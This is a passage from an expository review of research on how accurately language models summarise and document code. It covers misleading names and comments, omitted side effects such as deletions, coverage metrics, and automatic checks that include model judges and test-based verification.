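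The researchers told models that names might have been altered, showed them examples, and asked them to replace all names with neutral ones before summarizing. This raised some scores on code with false names, but none reached the level for the original code. They also trained smaller models on code with neutral names. One of these, CodeT5, improved from 11.7 to 15.0 on code with false names but dropped from 22.6 to 20.9 on the original code. All of these scores measure word overlap, not how many false statements the remedies prevented.

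### People and misleading names

Programmers also rely on names, so comparing them with models helps show whether the problem is peculiar to models. In *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026) compared seven small models with 50 computer science undergraduates from an earlier study. Both groups predicted the output of 20 short Python and JavaScript functions. Five of the models did so badly on the original code that their results reveal little about the effect of renaming. The table gives the results for the other two models and the students.

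| | Original names | Uninformative names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% |
| SmolLM3-3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% |

Both models handled uninformative names but lost 11 to 12 points with misleading ones, the same pattern as in the choice between two descriptions. The students' overall results barely changed. The most experienced students did better with misleading names, perhaps because they stopped trusting the names and traced the code. However, they were a fraction of the 50 students, so the improvement could easily be due to chance.

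The models' losses also differed between languages. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B fell from 58% to 38% on JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% on Python. Each language had ten functions, so a few difficult ones could account for much of that gap.

The models' confidence was not a reliable warning sign. On a separate set of 50 tasks, Le, Nguyen and Nguyen used the probabilities the models assigned to their own words to compare confidence in wrong answers under uninformative and misleading names. Confidence was higher with misleading names in 24 tasks and lower in 26.

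### Changing the logic and keeping familiar code

Hallu-Eval, a dataset presented at a software engineering conference in July 2026, pairs ordinary pieces of code with copies in which its creators altered the logic rather than the names. It also includes hand-assigned labels. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a small model from 2024, wrote unfaithful summaries for 17% of the ordinary code and 97% of the altered code.

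A model that described the logic accurately would have done about equally well on the original and altered code. The tested model almost always missed the alterations or described them incorrectly. This matters to readers who want help finding a bug, because a bug is often a small change to otherwise familiar code. A summary that describes what the code would do without that change hides the bug.

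The 97% applies only to code deliberately altered to cause errors. If one function in a hundred caused errors at that rate and the rest were ordinary, the overall rate would be 0.99 × 17% + 0.01 × 97%, or 17.8%. That is less than one percentage point above the rate for ordinary code, so a study of typical functions could miss the weakness.

The figure also doesn't show that names caused the errors. The altered code has a similar structure to the original, so a model may describe the version it memorized. Experimenters could check this by giving the altered code neutral names. If most of the errors disappeared, names would be the likely cause, and if they remained, the likely cause would be memorization or careless reading. GPT-4o repeated old outputs for new inputs, which suggests that names and memorization are linked, since a familiar name can trigger recall of a familiar program.

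### Misleading comments

Comments are also natural language that the computer ignores when it runs the code, and they go out of date when someone edits a function without updating them. Maharaj and colleagues found a naturally occurring case of a model relying on a comment, in which the summary took its input format from a commented-out line.

Lam, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this on a larger scale in *CodeCrash*. They had GPT-4o write comments that contradict what code does, checked them by hand, and inserted them into Python programs from two benchmarks with 1,279 questions in all. Seventeen models then predicted the programs' outputs without first reasoning step by step. The false comments lowered accuracy by 13.5 points on average. The same kind of false message in print statements lowered it by 13.3 points, and replacing the names with neutral ones lowered it by 4.6 points.

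Telling the models to ignore comments did almost nothing on its own. GPT-4o got 64.5% right on the clean contest programs and 45.7% with false comments, which rose only to 45.9% when it was told to ignore all comments. Reasoning step by step helped much more. With false comments, DeepSeek-V3 reached 70.2% when it reasoned first and 82.1% when it was also told to ignore comments. Both figures are well below its 92.1% on clean code.

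A second kind of comment gave a plausible but wrong hint about the result. Step-by-step reasoning protected GPT-4o from these hints almost completely, but o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, was badly affected. At its high effort setting, the hints reduced its accuracy on the contest questions from 100% to 71.6%. The drop was smaller at the low setting. Not all reasoning models share this weakness, since DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B lost about one point or less on the same questions.

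QwQ-32B's accuracy came with much longer reasoning, and in 4 of 479 tasks that reasoning got out of control. In one, the model computed the correct output, then turned to the false hint and recalculated repeatedly. It ended by writing "Hmm" more than 12,000 times.

All of these are errors in predicting output, and Lam and colleagues did not ask for summaries. But a model can repeat a false comment more easily in a summary, because the comment is already a plain-language description, whereas giving an exact output requires the model to at least attempt the calculation.

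### Newer models

No published experiment appears to measure on a large sample how often models released since late 2025 follow false names when summarizing code. The closest evidence is a test of output prediction and a case study of one model.

*How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026) replaced the names in short Python functions with random names that are common in popular projects. The new names were mostly irrelevant to the function, but not deliberately misleading.

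| Model | Original code | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 99.2% | 75.8% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 97.2% | 93.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.2% | 98.4% |

Other changes lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy nearly as much as changing the names did, so its result may not show heavy dependence on names. Its accuracy was 76.4% after the researchers rearranged the code without changing its behavior, 79.6% when they kept the code and changed the inputs, and 76.2% when they kept both and only added instructions about types and errors to the prompt. The 99% therefore seems to have depended on the exact form of the original questions, which are public and may have been in the training data.

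The researchers used each model's default settings, so GPT-5.2 might do better with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Pro's result is more informative about names because it shows that a strong model can trace short functions almost perfectly when their names are irrelevant, although misleading names might be harder.

*Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (Guzmán Lorenzo, 2026) tested Claude Opus 4.6 on code with plainly wrong names. One program arranged a network diagram by simulating forces between its points, and the altered version named the force that pushes points apart `attraction`. On readable code, Opus corrected the wrong names in every test, for instance by following the signs in the calculation. Wrong comments had no effect. Each of these tests was run once.

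The outcome changed when the code was obfuscated, so that it ran as before but was hard to read. When asked to make the code readable again, Opus kept wrong names in all eight standard runs of the first program and in all five runs of a second, which searches for the shortest route across a grid. Yet in 15 of the 17 runs of the first program where a wrong name survived, the model also described the operation correctly in a comment or in the accompanying text. For example, a line could define `attraction` next to a comment about the strength of repulsion.

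Instructions to check the names against the mathematics failed in all 12 runs. Guzmán Lorenzo had much more success asking for a fresh implementation: `attraction` survived in only one of five runs, and none of the wrong names survived in the route-finding program. Opus could evidently work out suitable names, so a failure to understand the logic does not explain why it kept the bad ones.

Opus may have copied the names without being misled by them. Someone who restores a damaged document usually keeps the original wording, including the mistakes, and a model asked to restore code might treat names the same way. Opus also kept `combustion` as the name for the repelling force in all five runs with such meaningless names, which supports this reading. A model misled by names should have been less likely to keep one that made no sense. If this reading is right, Opus usually described the code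 faithfully in prose but left false names in the code itself.

The evidence is thin, covering two programs with three to six runs for each variation. The same person designed the tests and judged whether the comments were correct, while knowing which names were wrong. A program did the main count of surviving names, and a second model agreed with it on 17 of 20 outputs.

In a small follow-up, new sessions of Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 received the restored code, which still contained the wrong names, and checked each name. Each model flagged wrong names in two of three runs, but neither fully corrected the code in any run. A model later asked to summarize that code would face the same conflict between names and logic, but in readable code with the correct comments as a clue.

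## Counts of side effects that descriptions leave out

The error rates from expert comparison include false statements but leave out omissions. Under the labeling rules of Kang et al., Maharaj et al. and Bae et al., a description of `backup.sh` that never mentions deletion would pass, and so would "Runs rsync on some notes".

Rules like these can even reward leaving things out. Suppose a three-sentence description of `backup.sh` has one error. It says the script deletes extra files from `notes/`, but the script deletes them from `/mnt/backup/`. With four checks per sentence, as in Bae and colleagues' method, the description passes 11 of 12 and scores 0.92. Cutting the faulty sentence raises the score to 1.0 (8/8) but also removes the reader's only warning that the script deletes anything.

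### Coverage, worked on `backup.sh`

The coverage of a description is its recall, applied to effects:

coverage = relevant effects mentioned correctly / all relevant effects

For harmful effects, the miss rate is 1 minus coverage.

To calculate coverage, someone first has to list what the code does. The table lists six effects of `backup.sh` and scores two descriptions from the opening section. Description A is the faithful one. Description B, the example of an omission, mentions only copying new and changed files and preserving their permissions and times.

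| Effect | A mentions it | B mentions it |
|---|---|---|
| Reads the files in `notes/` | Yes | Yes |
| Reads file sizes and times in `/mnt/backup/` | No | No |
| Adds new files to `/mnt/backup/` | Yes | Yes |
| Replaces changed files there | Yes | Yes |
| Sets permissions and times on the copies | No | Yes |
| Deletes files there that are not in `notes/` | Yes | No |

If all six effects count equally, both descriptions cover 67% of them (4/6), although only A mentions the deletion. The scores differ once the list reflects what a particular reader needs.

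| Reader | Relevant effects | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| About to run the script | Adding, replacing, deleting | 3/3 | 2/3 |
| Worried about losing files | Replacing, deleting | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Tracing a permissions fault | Setting permissions | 0/1 | 1/1 |

Coverage also depends on how detailed the list of effects is. If its only entry were "changes the contents of `/mnt/backup/`", both descriptions would score 100%. A coverage figure therefore means little without the list used to calculate it.

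### Who decides which effects matter

Running code can show what it changes, but people still have to judge which changes matter. For *CAREFUL-Bench*, Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) ran 128 functions in simulated services, including a file system, a messaging app and a travel agency. They compared the stored data before and after each run and found that 49 functions change it. Four annotators (the two authors and two Claude models) then judged which of the 49 were destructive, meaning that they delete or overwrite data, reach other people, move money or act on the physical world.

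The annotators all agreed on 38 of the 49 functions. Only the models counted overwriting a file as destructive, and only the humans counted removing an empty directory. A preliminary majority vote among three annotators gave 17 destructive functions. The final rule, which counts a function if any of the four annotators did, gave 24. Documentation that disclosed only the first 17 would have a miss rate of zero under the preliminary rule and 29% (7/24) under the final one. Whether overwriting counts also changes the miss rate of Description B for `backup.sh`, which is 100% if deletion is the only harmful effect and 50% if overwriting is harmful too.

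A description that mentioned everything would avoid these judgments, but it would no longer be a summary. *Towards Understanding Omission in Dialogue Summarization* (2022) contrasts summaries, whose sources contain much that is redundant, with translations, where most words in the source should have a counterpart.

Rating scales for code summaries treat omissions differently. The scale in *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) defines content adequacy as covering all the information that can be inferred from the code, and rates unnecessary information separately. One of the scales collected in *Simple and Effective Baselines for Code Summarisation Evaluation* (2025) has raters judge whether a summary lacks important information in a way that can hinder understanding of the method, which is closer to what a reader needs. But someone may understand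 a method well enough to maintain it and still not know enough to run it safely. Description B might satisfy a rater who is thinking about comprehension, because it conveys the general idea of a backup script.

### Omissions in generated descriptions

No published study appears to report how often current models omit deletions, file writes or network requests from their descriptions of code. The closest measurements cover missing information of any kind, mostly in the output of older systems.

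Missing information was a common fault before large language models took over the task. In *Code to Comment Translation* (2021), a study of three earlier neural models, it was the largest category of error, with 148 of 535 cases (28%). Programmers in *Semantic Similarity Metrics for Evaluating Source Code Summarization* (2022) rated another such model's summaries from 1 (strongly agree) to 4 (strongly disagree). The average was 2.85 for completeness, 2.64 for accuracy and 1.88 for conciseness, so they found the summaries concise but somewhat incomplete. In *Generating Summaries for Methods of Event-Driven Programs* (2018), a study of Android code, judges reported that 45.0% of summaries left out a few necessary parts and only 25.9% covered everything essential. These figures do not separate omitted side effects, such as a deletion, from other omissions, such as a parameter. *Code to Comment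 Translation* calls for more work on which missing information is critical.

Some newer studies measure completeness by checking whether a text has the expected parts. Yang, Simoulin and colleagues (2025) built *DocAgent*, a documentation system, at Meta and scored each text by the share of required sections it contained. The required sections depend on the code. For example, a function with parameters needs a section on its arguments, and one that can raise an error needs a section on errors. GPT-4o mini scored 0.815 when prompted directly and 0.934 as part of DocAgent. But the scheme has no section for side effects, so documentation for a function that erases a directory could score 1.0 without mentioning the erasure. *Remember Your Trace* also measures completeness by checking for expected sections and code elements.

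In *Ensemble Methodology for Reference-Free Confidence Estimation in LLM-based Code Summarization* (2026), Colombo, Tokkar and colleagues come closest to a direct count of omitted side effects. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, summarize sections of a credit card system written in COBOL, an old language still common in banking. The prompt asked for effects on stored state as well as purpose, conditions, inputs and outputs. A model judge looked for missing logic, and experts with at least 15 years of mainframe experience compared the summaries with their own.

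The experts confirmed omissions in eight sections, which the paper reports as 27%. Three summaries left out file error handling, three left out branches for unusual cases, and two described data validation incompletely. In another example, a summary stated that the code "generates reports" but did not explain that there are three types with different selection rules. A programmer rewriting the system would need these kinds of detail.

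The sample size is unclear, however. The text describes 100 sections of code, but the results table adds up to 30, and eight is 27% of 30, not of 100. If the experts reviewed all 100, the rate would be 8%. The paper also doesn't list deletions or other state changes separately, so neither figure is a miss rate for side effects.

Summaries seem more likely to omit details when the code is longer. In *Hierarchical Repository-Level Code Summarization for Business Applications Using Local LLMs* (2025), researchers gave models whole source files and checked by hand which parts the summaries mentioned. Llama 3.2 left out about 11% of functions and 24% of variables, and GPT-4 left out 9% and 11%. They gave credit for even a partial account of a function's purpose, so a summary could get full credit if it mentioned a cleanup function but not that the function deletes customer records.

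Another way to find omissions is to alter the code. In *Using Mutation-Analysis to Examine an LLM's Ability to Summarize Code* (2026), researchers made small changes to programs and asked GPT-4 to summarize the changed versions. Some summaries were wrong because they described the original behavior. Others were so general that they fitted both versions, as description B fits the rsync command with and without `--delete`.

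A study of bug report summaries allows a rough comparison of omissions with fabrications, though it doesn't cover descriptions of code. In *Empirical Analysis and Detection of Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Bug Report Summaries*, Nirujan, Patil and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.2 condense 80 Mozilla reports into three parts: steps to reproduce the fault, what happened, and what should have happened. Three annotators labeled the text as supported, incomplete or fabricated, with a kappa of 0.85. They found missing information in 47.9% and fabricated content in 12.3%.

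Omissions were about four times as common as inventions. The abstract applies these percentages to whole summaries, but the body of the paper refers to segments of summaries, so 47.9% may not mean that nearly half the summaries omitted something. The researchers capped the output at 90 or 180 tokens (words or pieces of words), which probably forced some omissions. The ratio may be quite different for code, but it shows how much a study can miss by counting only what a model adds.

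### Exceptions and side effects missing from published documentation

Published documentation provides larger counts, although people wrote much of it. Undocumented exceptions are the easiest omissions to count. An exception signals that something has gone wrong, and it can stop the program if the calling code does not handle it. Programmers need to know about it before they use a function, although it is not a side effect in itself.

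*Documentation vs. Code Patterns* (2026) examines tools that predict when Java code should raise an exception. In samples from SF110, a collection of Java projects, the documentation described the expected exception in only 17% to 47% of cases, depending on the tool's sample. Deleting those descriptions barely changed the tools' accuracy, probably because the tools also took the code as input. Someone who reads only the documentation could miss the exceptions it leaves out.

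Crash records can show which of these omissions matter without anyone having to judge their importance in advance. *The Exception Handling Riddle* compares the exceptions in ten versions of the Android API with the API's documentation and with records of 901,274 app crashes. Almost 10% of the undocumented exceptions appeared in the crashes. The rest may matter less, or may not have occurred in the apps that supplied the records. According to XRDS's *Unchecked Exceptions*, a blog post about an earlier study of Android, documenting specific exceptions could have prevented 19% of the crashes examined. That estimate holds only if programmers would have read the documentation and acted on it.

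The largest count of undisclosed changes to stored data and undisclosed network requests comes from tools that programmers publish for AI agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside software. An agent chooses a tool by reading its description and normally does not see its code. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to compare 17,030 of these descriptions with the code. They define an undeclared side effect as any effect of the code that the description does not disclose. In their opening example, a tool described as a weather lookup also stores the city, updates the user's profile and reports the query to an analytics service.

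The model flagged 1,907 tools (11.2%) as inconsistent with their descriptions. In 24.8% of these, or about 470 tools, the main fault was an undeclared side effect, such as changing stored data, using excessive resources or sending data elsewhere. These 470 are 2.8% of all the tools checked, but they may be a larger share of the tools that have side effects to disclose. If one tool in five had a side effect worth mentioning, for example, the 470 would be 14% of those tools.

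The true number of inconsistent tools is probably higher than 1,907. Human reviewers found 5 inconsistent tools among 200 that the model had passed. At that rate, about 380 of the 15,123 tools it passed would be inconsistent, compared with roughly 75 false alarms among those it flagged. The review does not show how many of the missed cases involved side effects.

According to Kovalenko and Redchych, none of the 128 function descriptions they examined indicates that a call deletes, sends or pays. However, names such as `delete_message` and `book_flight` make some effects fairly obvious. When the researchers added effect labels to the descriptions, none of the eight models they tested behaved measurably differently. The models may already have inferred the effects from the names, or they may have ignored the labels.

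### A study that would measure the miss rate

To measure omissions directly, researchers would first run real scripts and commands in an isolated environment that records file changes and network requests. Each script would need inputs that trigger all its effects. For example, `backup.sh` deletes nothing when the destination has no extra files. Kovalenko and Redchych handled a similar problem by testing functions from up to 40 starting states. Researchers would also have to read the code for effects that no test had triggered.

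People who run such scripts at work would then mark the effects they would want to know about before running one. They should do this before seeing any descriptions, so that a fluent summary does not influence their choices. Where they disagree, the study could report the miss rate both for effects that everyone marked and for effects that at least one person marked.

Several current models would describe each script at a few fixed lengths. Raters who did not know which model wrote a description would label every marked effect as mentioned, omitted or misstated. They would need a rule for vague wording, such as "syncs the folders", which may or may not disclose deletion. They could test this by showing other readers the description and asking what happens to a file that exists only in the destination folder.

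The study should also include a harmless version of each script, such as `backup.sh` without `--delete`. Otherwise a model could get a miss rate of zero by warning about deletion every time. With 400 scripts that each have one harmful effect, a measured miss rate of 10% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. The study would need about 400 scripts each for deletions, overwrites and network requests to measure them separately with the same precision.

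## Automatic checks, tested against human labels

Checking one long summary by hand can take an expert half an hour, so a tool that writes thousands of them needs an automatic check. Some checks only compare words, others use a language model to read the code, and the most demanding run the code. Researchers test a check by comparing its results with labels from people who have read the code.

### Word overlap

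The oldest checks compare a generated summary with a reference summary and ignore the code. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures the share of word sequences in the generated summary that also appear in the reference, for each length from one to four words. The score is the geometric mean of these four shares, with a penalty for summaries shorter than the reference. ROUGE-1, which comes from text summarization, is the share of the reference's words that appear in the generated summary.

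Suppose the reference is "Copies new files and deletes extra files in the backup folder".

| Generated summary | True? | ROUGE-1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies new files and keeps extra files in the backup folder | No | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Makes the backup match the source, removing anything else it contains | Yes | 0.18 | 0 |

The false summary differs from the reference by one word, so it shares 10 of 11 words, 8 of 10 pairs, 6 of 9 triples and 4 of 8 runs of four. The true summary shares only "the backup". A single word also matters less in longer summaries, and changing one word in a 50-word summary would lower BLEU from 1 to about 0.95. Some errors don't affect ROUGE-1, since "copies notes to backup" and "copies backup to notes" contain the same words.

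Bae and colleagues measured how well such scores agree with human grades of generated summaries, one for each of 1,825 Python and 230 Java functions. The grades ranged from 1 (highly inconsistent with the code) to 5 (highly consistent). The table shows the average of the Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations with these grades.

| Method | Python | Java |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| ROUGE-L, a variant of ROUGE that takes word order into account | 0.04 | 0.17 |
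| Sentence-BERT, which compares meanings instead of words | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| Model judge that gives one overall grade | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| G-Eval, a widely used model judge | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| ReFEree, Bae and colleagues' own method | 0.46 | 0.48 |

For Python, the reference-based scores have almost no relation to the human grades. The relation is slightly stronger for Java, but the Java sample is much smaller.

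Overlap scores can also mislead someone choosing between models. Liu and colleagues labeled review comments from three models, and CCT5 had both the highest BLEU score and the highest error rate.

### Similarity and confidence

Kang and colleagues tested nine automatic checks on the 141 GPT-3 comments whose accuracy they could label with confidence:

- BLEU and Sentence-BERT, which compare the comment with the programmer's own
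- CodeBERT and CodeT5, two models trained on source code, which measure how similar the comment is to the code
- Deep-JIT and DocChecker, which researchers had trained to find comments that disagree with code
- GPT-3 itself, asked whether the comment and the code were consistent, once with step-by-step reasoning and once without
- CID, a method for finding wrong answers in conversations about software libraries

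None of the nine gave significantly different scores to accurate and inaccurate comments. The p-values ranged from 0.16 to 0.75, all above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real relation.

With 141 comments, a correlation below about 0.17 would not reach significance, so some of the nine checks may still be weakly related to accuracy. But a relation that weak would not help much in deciding whether to trust a particular comment. CodeBERT looked promising on the GPT-3 comments, but on StarCoder's comments it tended to give the inaccurate ones better scores.

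Liu and colleagues tested 26 measures on review comments and commit messages. They report ROC-AUC, the probability that a measure gives a randomly chosen faulty text a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen sound one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect measure gives 1. The best single measure reached 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages.

For review comments, the best measure was a model's confidence, based on the scores it gives each word, on the assumption that a model is less sure of something it made up. One of the paper's examples shows why this often fails. A comment suggested passing a parameter that both the old and the new code already passed. The model was highly confident in the several method names in the comment because it could copy them from the code. The actual change, which added the value `false`, had little influence on the comment.

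Different measures flagged different texts, so combining them helped. The combination reached a ROC-AUC of 0.69 for review comments and 0.75 for commit messages, and scored almost as high without any measure that needs a reference text. Even at 0.75, the combination ranks a sound text as more suspicious than a faulty one a quarter of the time.

### Asking a model directly

The obvious approach is to ask a language model whether the description and the code agree, but models tend to flag almost every description as inconsistent with the code.

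In *DocPrism* (2025), Xu, Wahab and colleagues gave models 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects, along with the programmers' own documentation. With ordinary prompts, Llama 3.1 70B flagged at least 90% of the functions as inconsistent with their documentation, and GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%. A major reason was that the models reported details missing from the documentation as inconsistencies. Asking them not to do this barely reduced the number of flagged functions.

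DocPrism has the model fill in a form. The model first summarizes the documentation and the code, then answers separate questions about whether the documentation describes something the code doesn't do, whether the two conflict, and whether the code does something the documentation doesn't mention. A program discards the answers to the last question. This reduced the share of functions flagged to 17%, and 63% of those flags were correct. Giving the model a separate place to report omissions seems to stop it from presenting them as contradictions.

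But the discarded answers may include what a reader most needs to know. In Xu and colleagues' example of a harmless omission, the documentation doesn't mention that the code moves to the start of a list before reading from it. The filter would treat an unmentioned deletion the same way.

About a third of DocPrism's false alarms arose because the model's input left out a function that the code called. For example, one function's documentation says that it prints "bug information", and its code prints the result of `info()`. The model flagged the code for not clearly handling bug information, because the input didn't show what `info()` returned. Another 48% of the false alarms came from faulty reasoning about the code or the documentation.

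The wording of the question matters too. Kiecker, Sparka and colleagues (2026), in *CASCADE*, asked GPT-4.1-mini about the Java method `startsWithAny`, whose documentation wrongly says that it ignores case. The model usually missed the error when asked whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, but sometimes caught it when asked whether they were consistent. Across 142 pairs of methods and documentation, half of them inconsistent, the model's precision was between 0.53 and 0.59, depending on the question and how much surrounding code it saw. Flagging pairs at random would give 0.50.

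### Checking names and sentences separately

One remedy is to replace the broad question with many narrow ones. Maharaj and colleagues do this by tracing each name in a summary back to the code. Their approach works as follows on the summary of `getJobID`, the method that only returns −1.

1. A parser, a program that breaks code into its parts, lists the names in the code, including `getJobID` and its parameter `jobName`.
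2. A language model lists the names in the summary. Because models sometimes invent names at this step, a program removes any that the summary doesn't contain.
3. The program matches the two lists. The summary mentions a variable called `jobStatus`, which the code doesn't have, so any sentence about it counts as unsupported.
4. For each name that does match, the program collects the sentences that mention it, and a model judges whether they describe it correctly. The claim that the method uses `jobName` to look up a job in a database fails, because the code never does this.
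5. A summary with at least one wrongly described name counts as faulty.

On the 411 labeled summaries, this raised GPT-4o's macro-F1 to 0.73, from 0.28 when it was given the whole summary and asked to list the errors. About a third of the summaries were faulty, so a check that flagged every summary would have scored 0.24 and one that flagged none 0.41. GPT-4o therefore seems to have flagged nearly everything when given whole summaries, as the models did in Xu and colleagues' tests.

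Tracing names helped other models less. Gemini 2.0 Flash's score rose from 0.42 to 0.64, and Llama 3.1 70B's from 0.38 to 0.54. When the code called a function they could not see, some models accepted false descriptions because the descriptions matched the function's name. A judge can therefore be misled by names, just as the model that wrote the summary can.

The method can also miss an error when the summary and the code write a name differently, such as "prepared statement" for `PreparedStatement`. It can raise a false alarm when a summary correctly explains the code with an expanded version of it, because the expanded version contains names that are not in the original. It may also miss a false sentence that names nothing in the code.

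ReFEree checks sentences instead of names. It first searches the project for the functions, classes and variables that the code uses directly. A model then applies the four criteria (name, type, functionality and relevance) to each sentence. If f(s, c) is 1 when sentence s passes criterion c and 0 when it fails, the score is

score = (sum of f(s, c) over all sentences and criteria) / (number of sentences × number of criteria)

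Suppose one sentence in a five-sentence description of `backup.sh` falsely states that the script never deletes anything. That sentence fails the functionality criterion and passes the other three, so the description passes 19 of 20 checks and scores 0.95. Adding four true but unimportant sentences would raise the score to 0.97 (35/36). An error about a harmless detail would lower the score just as much as the error about deletion. Anyone using ReFEree to protect readers should therefore look at the failed checks as well as the average.

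ReFEree checks sentences separately and uses the related code, and both seem to matter. In the Python test, its correlation was 0.459. Checking sentences separately without the related code gave 0.404, hardly better than G-Eval's 0.400, and giving G-Eval the related code raised its correlation only to 0.418. ReFEree's scores also changed less when the researchers reworded its instructions.

### Seeded errors and the labels

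Bae and colleagues' test differs from everyday use because all its summaries contain deliberate errors. Naturally written summaries had too few errors for a demanding test. The correlations therefore show only how well a method distinguishes bad summaries from worse ones, whereas readers usually want to know how well it distinguishes faithful summaries from faulty ones.

The human grades also depended partly on models, because three language models proposed each grade before three people kept or changed it. People who see a proposed answer are more likely to accept it, so the comparison may have favored the model judges.

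ReFEree's individual checks agreed with the labels 93% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many checks should have failed. In the `backup.sh` example, a program that passed every sentence on every criterion would be right on 19 of 20 checks, or 95%, and would miss the only error.

Good results on artificial errors may not carry over to real ones. Xu and colleagues tested C4RLLaMA, a model others had trained to find inconsistent comments. The inconsistent examples in its usual test set pair old documentation with newer code, although the two never appeared together in a project. On a sample from that set, 83% of C4RLLaMA's flags were correct. It also flagged all 500 Java functions that were tested with their real documentation, but only 8% of a sample of those flags were correct.

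The same caution applies to Hallu-Det, a detector introduced with the Hallu-Eval dataset. It first looks for clear errors about individual parts of the code, then rechecks doubtful cases using variations that keep the same meaning. It reached an F1 of 0.95 on summaries by Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the highest of any method in the comparison. How impressive that score is depends on the mix of deliberately altered and ordinary code, because 97% of the model's summaries of altered code were unfaithful. Flagging every summary as unfaithful would give an F1 of 0.98 on the altered code alone and 0.73 on an equal mix of the two.

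Hallu-Shield, from the same researchers, tries to prevent errors while a model is writing. A second model scores possible continuations and steers the first toward more faithful ones, without retraining it. This reduced the share of DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B's summaries that were unfaithful from 66% to 59%. A model judge preferred the summaries written with Hallu-Shield in 71.5% of comparisons.

### Stronger judges

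Some newer models do much better as judges, at least on short texts. *HalluJudge* (Tantithamthavorn, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 and GPT-5.1 on 143 review comments from Atlassian, a software company. Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-Coder and GPT-5 had written the comments. Two researchers labeled the comments independently, with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.84, and a third settled disagreements. They found 32 comments (22%) with at least one claim that the code change did not support. In a typical error, a comment warns of a database attack when the change doesn't touch any database query.

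The researchers tried four prompts. With the simplest, the judge graded the comment from 0 (fully supported by the change) to 4 (completely unsupported). With the most elaborate, the judge had to argue both that the comment was supported and that it was not, match each claim to lines of code, and check whether the comment went beyond the change.

| Judge | Simple prompt, F1 | Elaborate prompt, F1 |
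|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.75 | 0.76 |

These F1 scores seem to be averages of separate scores for the supported and unsupported comments. Gemini 3, the best judge, had a reported recall of 0.85, which can't be its recall on the 32 unsupported comments alone, because catching 27 gives 0.84 and catching 28 gives 0.88. Its recall on those comments could be below 0.85. A judge that never flagged anything would get an average F1 of 0.44, and Gemini 3 is clearly far better than that.

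Gemini 3 reached 0.82 with a simple prompt, whereas GPT-4o scored 0.28 when Maharaj and colleagues asked it directly about summaries. Better models probably explain part of this difference. The task was also easier in some ways, because a review comment makes fewer claims than a long summary, and a graded scale lets the judge give a rating instead of listing every possible fault. The simple prompt cost less than one cent per comment with either model, so cost is no obstacle to checking every comment this way.

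Tantithamthavorn and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with the reactions of Atlassian's programmers, who had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to 557 comments. Of the comments that the judges passed, 67% to 72% had a thumbs-up, only slightly more than the 66% among all 557. The judges also rejected at least 35% of the comments that programmers had liked. These reactions are a poor measure of faithfulness, because programmers may like a comment because it is useful and dislike a true one because it is trivial.

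Agreement between model judges and people can also be inflated when people recheck their labels only where the judge disagreed. In *Refusing the Impossible* (2026), a study of models that invent nonexistent features when writing code, a model judge agreed with human labels on 94% of 138 responses, with a kappa of 0.91. The researchers first labeled the responses without seeing the judge's output, but then reexamined every case where the judge disagreed. This can correct human mistakes, but it misses any that the judge also made, and each label changed to match the judge raises the agreement.

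### Testing the description by running the code

A judge that reads code can misread it. Running the code avoids this problem because the result doesn't depend on how convincing the description is. Kang and colleagues call their version of this approach document testing.

They give a model the generated comment and the method's signature (its name and inputs), but hide the method's code because the model might otherwise write tests that match the code instead of the comment. They also give it some information about the class and some existing tests as examples, to help it write tests that run. The model turns the comment into statements of the form "when this condition holds, the method does that" and writes three tests for each. A program then runs the tests on the real code and ignores any that don't compile.

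According to one comment, a method returns `null` (no value) if it doesn't recognize a column's name. The model wrote a test with the made-up column name `UnknownCol`, and the method raised an error instead. A programmer who sees this result knows which claim is wrong and can rerun the test to confirm it.

A failed test doesn't always mean that the comment is false, because the test itself may be wrong. Kang and colleagues therefore treat each result as evidence that changes the odds. Let p₁ be the probability that a test passes if the comment is accurate, and p₂ the probability if it is inaccurate. By Bayes' rule,

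P(accurate | pass) = p₁ × P(accurate) / P(pass)

P(inaccurate | pass) = p₂ × P(inaccurate) / P(pass)

Dividing the first equation by the second removes P(pass) and gives the odds that the comment is accurate:

odds after a pass = (p₁ / p₂) × odds before

A failure has probability 1 − p₁ if the comment is accurate and 1 − p₂ if it is not, so it multiplies the odds by (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂). After n passes and m failures,

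new odds = old odds × (p₁ / p₂)^n × ((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂))^m

Suppose four in five comments are accurate, so that the odds start at 4 to 1. Suppose also that a test passes with probability 0.8 for an accurate comment and 0.6 for an inaccurate one. Each pass then multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and each failure multiplies them by 0.2/0.4, or 0.5. After five passes and one failure, the odds are

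4 × 1.33^5 × 0.5 ≈ 8.4

This is a probability of about 89% (8.4/9.4), up from 80%.

Taking logarithms turns the formula into a simple score, n − w × m, where w is the number of passes needed to cancel one failure:

w = −log((1 − p₁) / (1 − p₂)) / log(p₁ / p₂)

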